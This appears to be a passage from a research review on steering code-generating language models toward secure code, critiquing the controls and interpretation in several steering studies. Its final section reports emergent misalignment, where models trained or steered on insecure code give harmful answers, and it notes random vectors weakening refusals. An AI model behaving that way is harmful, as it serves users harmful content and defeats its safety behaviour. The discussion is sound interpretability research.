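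CrypSteer also worked on misuses that Lu and colleagues had left out when computing the direction. The gains were 3.9 to 13.2 points, compared with 5.3 to 15.0 when all ten categories contributed. This is the best evidence here that one direction can cover different repairs, and a preference for a single token such as `SHA256` couldn't produce these gains.

However, many of the ten categories are similar. Three of the repairs replace a constant with a random value, and a fourth replaces an ordinary random generator with a cryptographic one. Two others increase a number, and two more replace an outdated hash function with SHA-256. Excluding one category therefore usually leaves a similar one in the data. Excluding all four repairs that involve randomness would be a harder test. Most of the ten are also local choices of the kind that Sternfeld and colleagues call secure defaults, so success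 on them provides little evidence about whether a direction reflects the path of an attacker's input through a program.

### Influence, use and meaning

Lu and colleagues found that adding and subtracting their direction had opposite effects, which is causal evidence that moving the hidden states along this direction changes the code the model writes. They also take it as causal evidence that the direction is a "shared representation of cryptographic API misuse", but the experiment doesn't show what the direction represents or whether the model normally relies on it.

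Steering can move a state much further than the model does by itself. Suppose each unit along v changes the model's preference for a placeholder over a pasted value by 2, and states on ordinary prompts lie between −0.1 and 0.1 along v. Steering by 3 units then changes the preference by 6, enough to alter many programs. The model's own variation along v changes the preference by at most 0.4, which may never affect whether it writes a placeholder or a pasted value.

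This is a real concern for CrypSteer because its push is so large. Its unit σ is the square root of the total variance of the program representations, and the method adds that length along a single direction. If the variance were spread evenly over Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the push would equal 64 standard deviations along that direction. The true figure is lower, because the variance is concentrated in fewer dimensions and single tokens vary more than averages over a program, but the push could still exceed any variation that occurs without steering. Wendlinger et al.'s vector at strength 1 has a more natural size, since it equals the average difference between the two answers. However, they add it at every token, while it normally appears only at an answer letter.

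To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers would have to remove its variation. Let u be the direction scaled to length 1, and let c be the average of h · u over ordinary states. Then

h ← h − (h · u − c)u

fixes every state at the average position along u and leaves the rest alone. If the model relies on this position, a request for secure code should improve its programs less than before. If the request works just as well, the model has another route to secure code, as it seemed to in Yan and Yao's test of warnings.

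A direction that separates secure from insecure code can also fail to steer a model toward secure code. Lu and colleagues steered with the mean difference between the hidden states of secure and insecure programs, for one misuse and one language at a time. For the choice between ordinary and cryptographic random generators, this lowered the average rate of secure programs in all five models, by 2 to 9 points. Yan and Yao found that a probe's weight vector was always a worse steering direction than the mean difference, even though probes are trained specifically to separate the two classes.

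A direction that makes code safer may represent something other than security, because many properties could have that effect as a by-product. The Phi-1.5 vector may only have made question marks more likely. Wendlinger's steering acts near the middle of the model, so later layers can turn it into more than a fixed bias towards certain tokens. In one printed example, the positively steered Llama 3.1 used placeholders and also passed the values separately, which none of the printed Phi-1.5 completions did. A general tendency towards careful, official-looking code could still explain this.

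Steering also affected the answer to a question unrelated to programming. Asked how to plan an event in the user's home town, Llama 3.1 steered at strength 3 recommended a location that was safe and complied with local regulations. This suggests that the direction isn't specific to code vulnerabilities, though it is a single example and the effect was weaker at smaller strengths.

Four controls would narrow down what a direction does:

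| Control | Explanation it tests | What the two studies did |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any disturbance makes code safer | Wendlinger and colleagues tested five on Llama 3.1; Lu and colleagues compared only security directions |
| Directions for other coding habits, such as adding error handling | The direction stands for careful or lengthy code | Neither steered with one |
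| Unrelated code and text | The push changes much besides security | Wendlinger and colleagues print one question, about the event |
| Tests that run the code | The code only looks safer | Wendlinger and colleagues used CWEval; Lu and colleagues checked structure and API choices |

With steering along v, 52.9% of programs were both secure and working, compared with 49.7% without steering and 49.0% with the random directions, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance. But the share of working programs that were secure was 61.9% with v, 61.5% without steering and 60.9% with the random directions, which are too close to tell apart. The control therefore confirms an effect on code quality in Llama 3.1 more than on security.

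Random directions are also a weak baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, so adding one barely moves the model's state along the directions that affect its output. A direction for another coding habit is a fairer comparison, because the model responds to it. Random vectors aren't always harmless, though. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors weakened models' refusals of harmful requests, so each model needs its own control.

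Running the code matters because a scanner can't detect every failure. In Wendlinger's SQL example, the negatively steered program inserts three values into a table and the positively steered one inserts four. Neither names the columns, so at most one of them can match the table's number of columns.

Lu and colleagues did not run their generated programs because the programs had no common inputs or outputs, and only 76 of 500 in an exploratory review suited a reusable test. Instead, they checked that each program parsed or compiled and made the required calls in a connected sequence. In a blinded review of 600 programs, one author agreed with the automatic security labels in 97% of cases. This supports the labels, but they cover only the targeted cryptographic choice.

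### Features found without labels

Sparse autoencoders offer a way around the (A)/(B) question, because training them requires no security labels. The best-known attempt is now history. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic reported features for unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet and tested their influence by forcing them on. Forcing a feature from its current value f to a chosen value c changes the hidden state by

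h ← h + (c − f)w

where w is the vector that the autoencoder uses to write that feature back into the hidden state. This is steering with a direction that the autoencoder found, so a change in the model's code again shows influence and leaves use and meaning open. The name "unsafe code" needs the crossed test as well.

Later work has brought such features closer to practical use, but what they mean remains unsettled. Lu and colleagues cite THEA, a 2026 method by El Husseini and colleagues that identifies features related to vulnerabilities in order to repair a model's output. They also cite *AxBench* by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which even simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. Melo, Mamede and colleagues, who used such features to find Java bugs, cite a test by Chaudhary and Geiger in which features separated geographic facts less well than individual neurons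 did, so features found without labels don't necessarily separate concepts more cleanly.

### A technical flaw or a sign of ill intent?

A model might represent insecure code as a technical flaw or as a sign that its author means harm. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In one control, the user asks for insecure code for teaching, so the flaw remains but the intent is innocent. Cao and colleagues ran the same prompts through Qwen3.5-27B and a copy trained on insecure code, subtracted the original's hidden states from the copy's, and added the average difference to the original model. It then gave more harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request they tested. This suggests that training on insecure code changes more than how a model represents technical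 flaws, but weaker refusals could produce the same result without any representation of intent. Directions from training on bad medical or financial advice had a similar effect, so it isn't specific to code. Cao and colleagues also cite a more direct result by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in which vectors that steered a model towards vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to open-ended questions. Wendlinger's reversed direction, by contrast, produced ordinary advice about the event. A similar teaching control could test a security direction by placing the same vulnerable query after a request from a security teacher and after one from an unsuspecting customer. A direction that encodes the flaw should give both the same score, while one that encodes ill intent should not.
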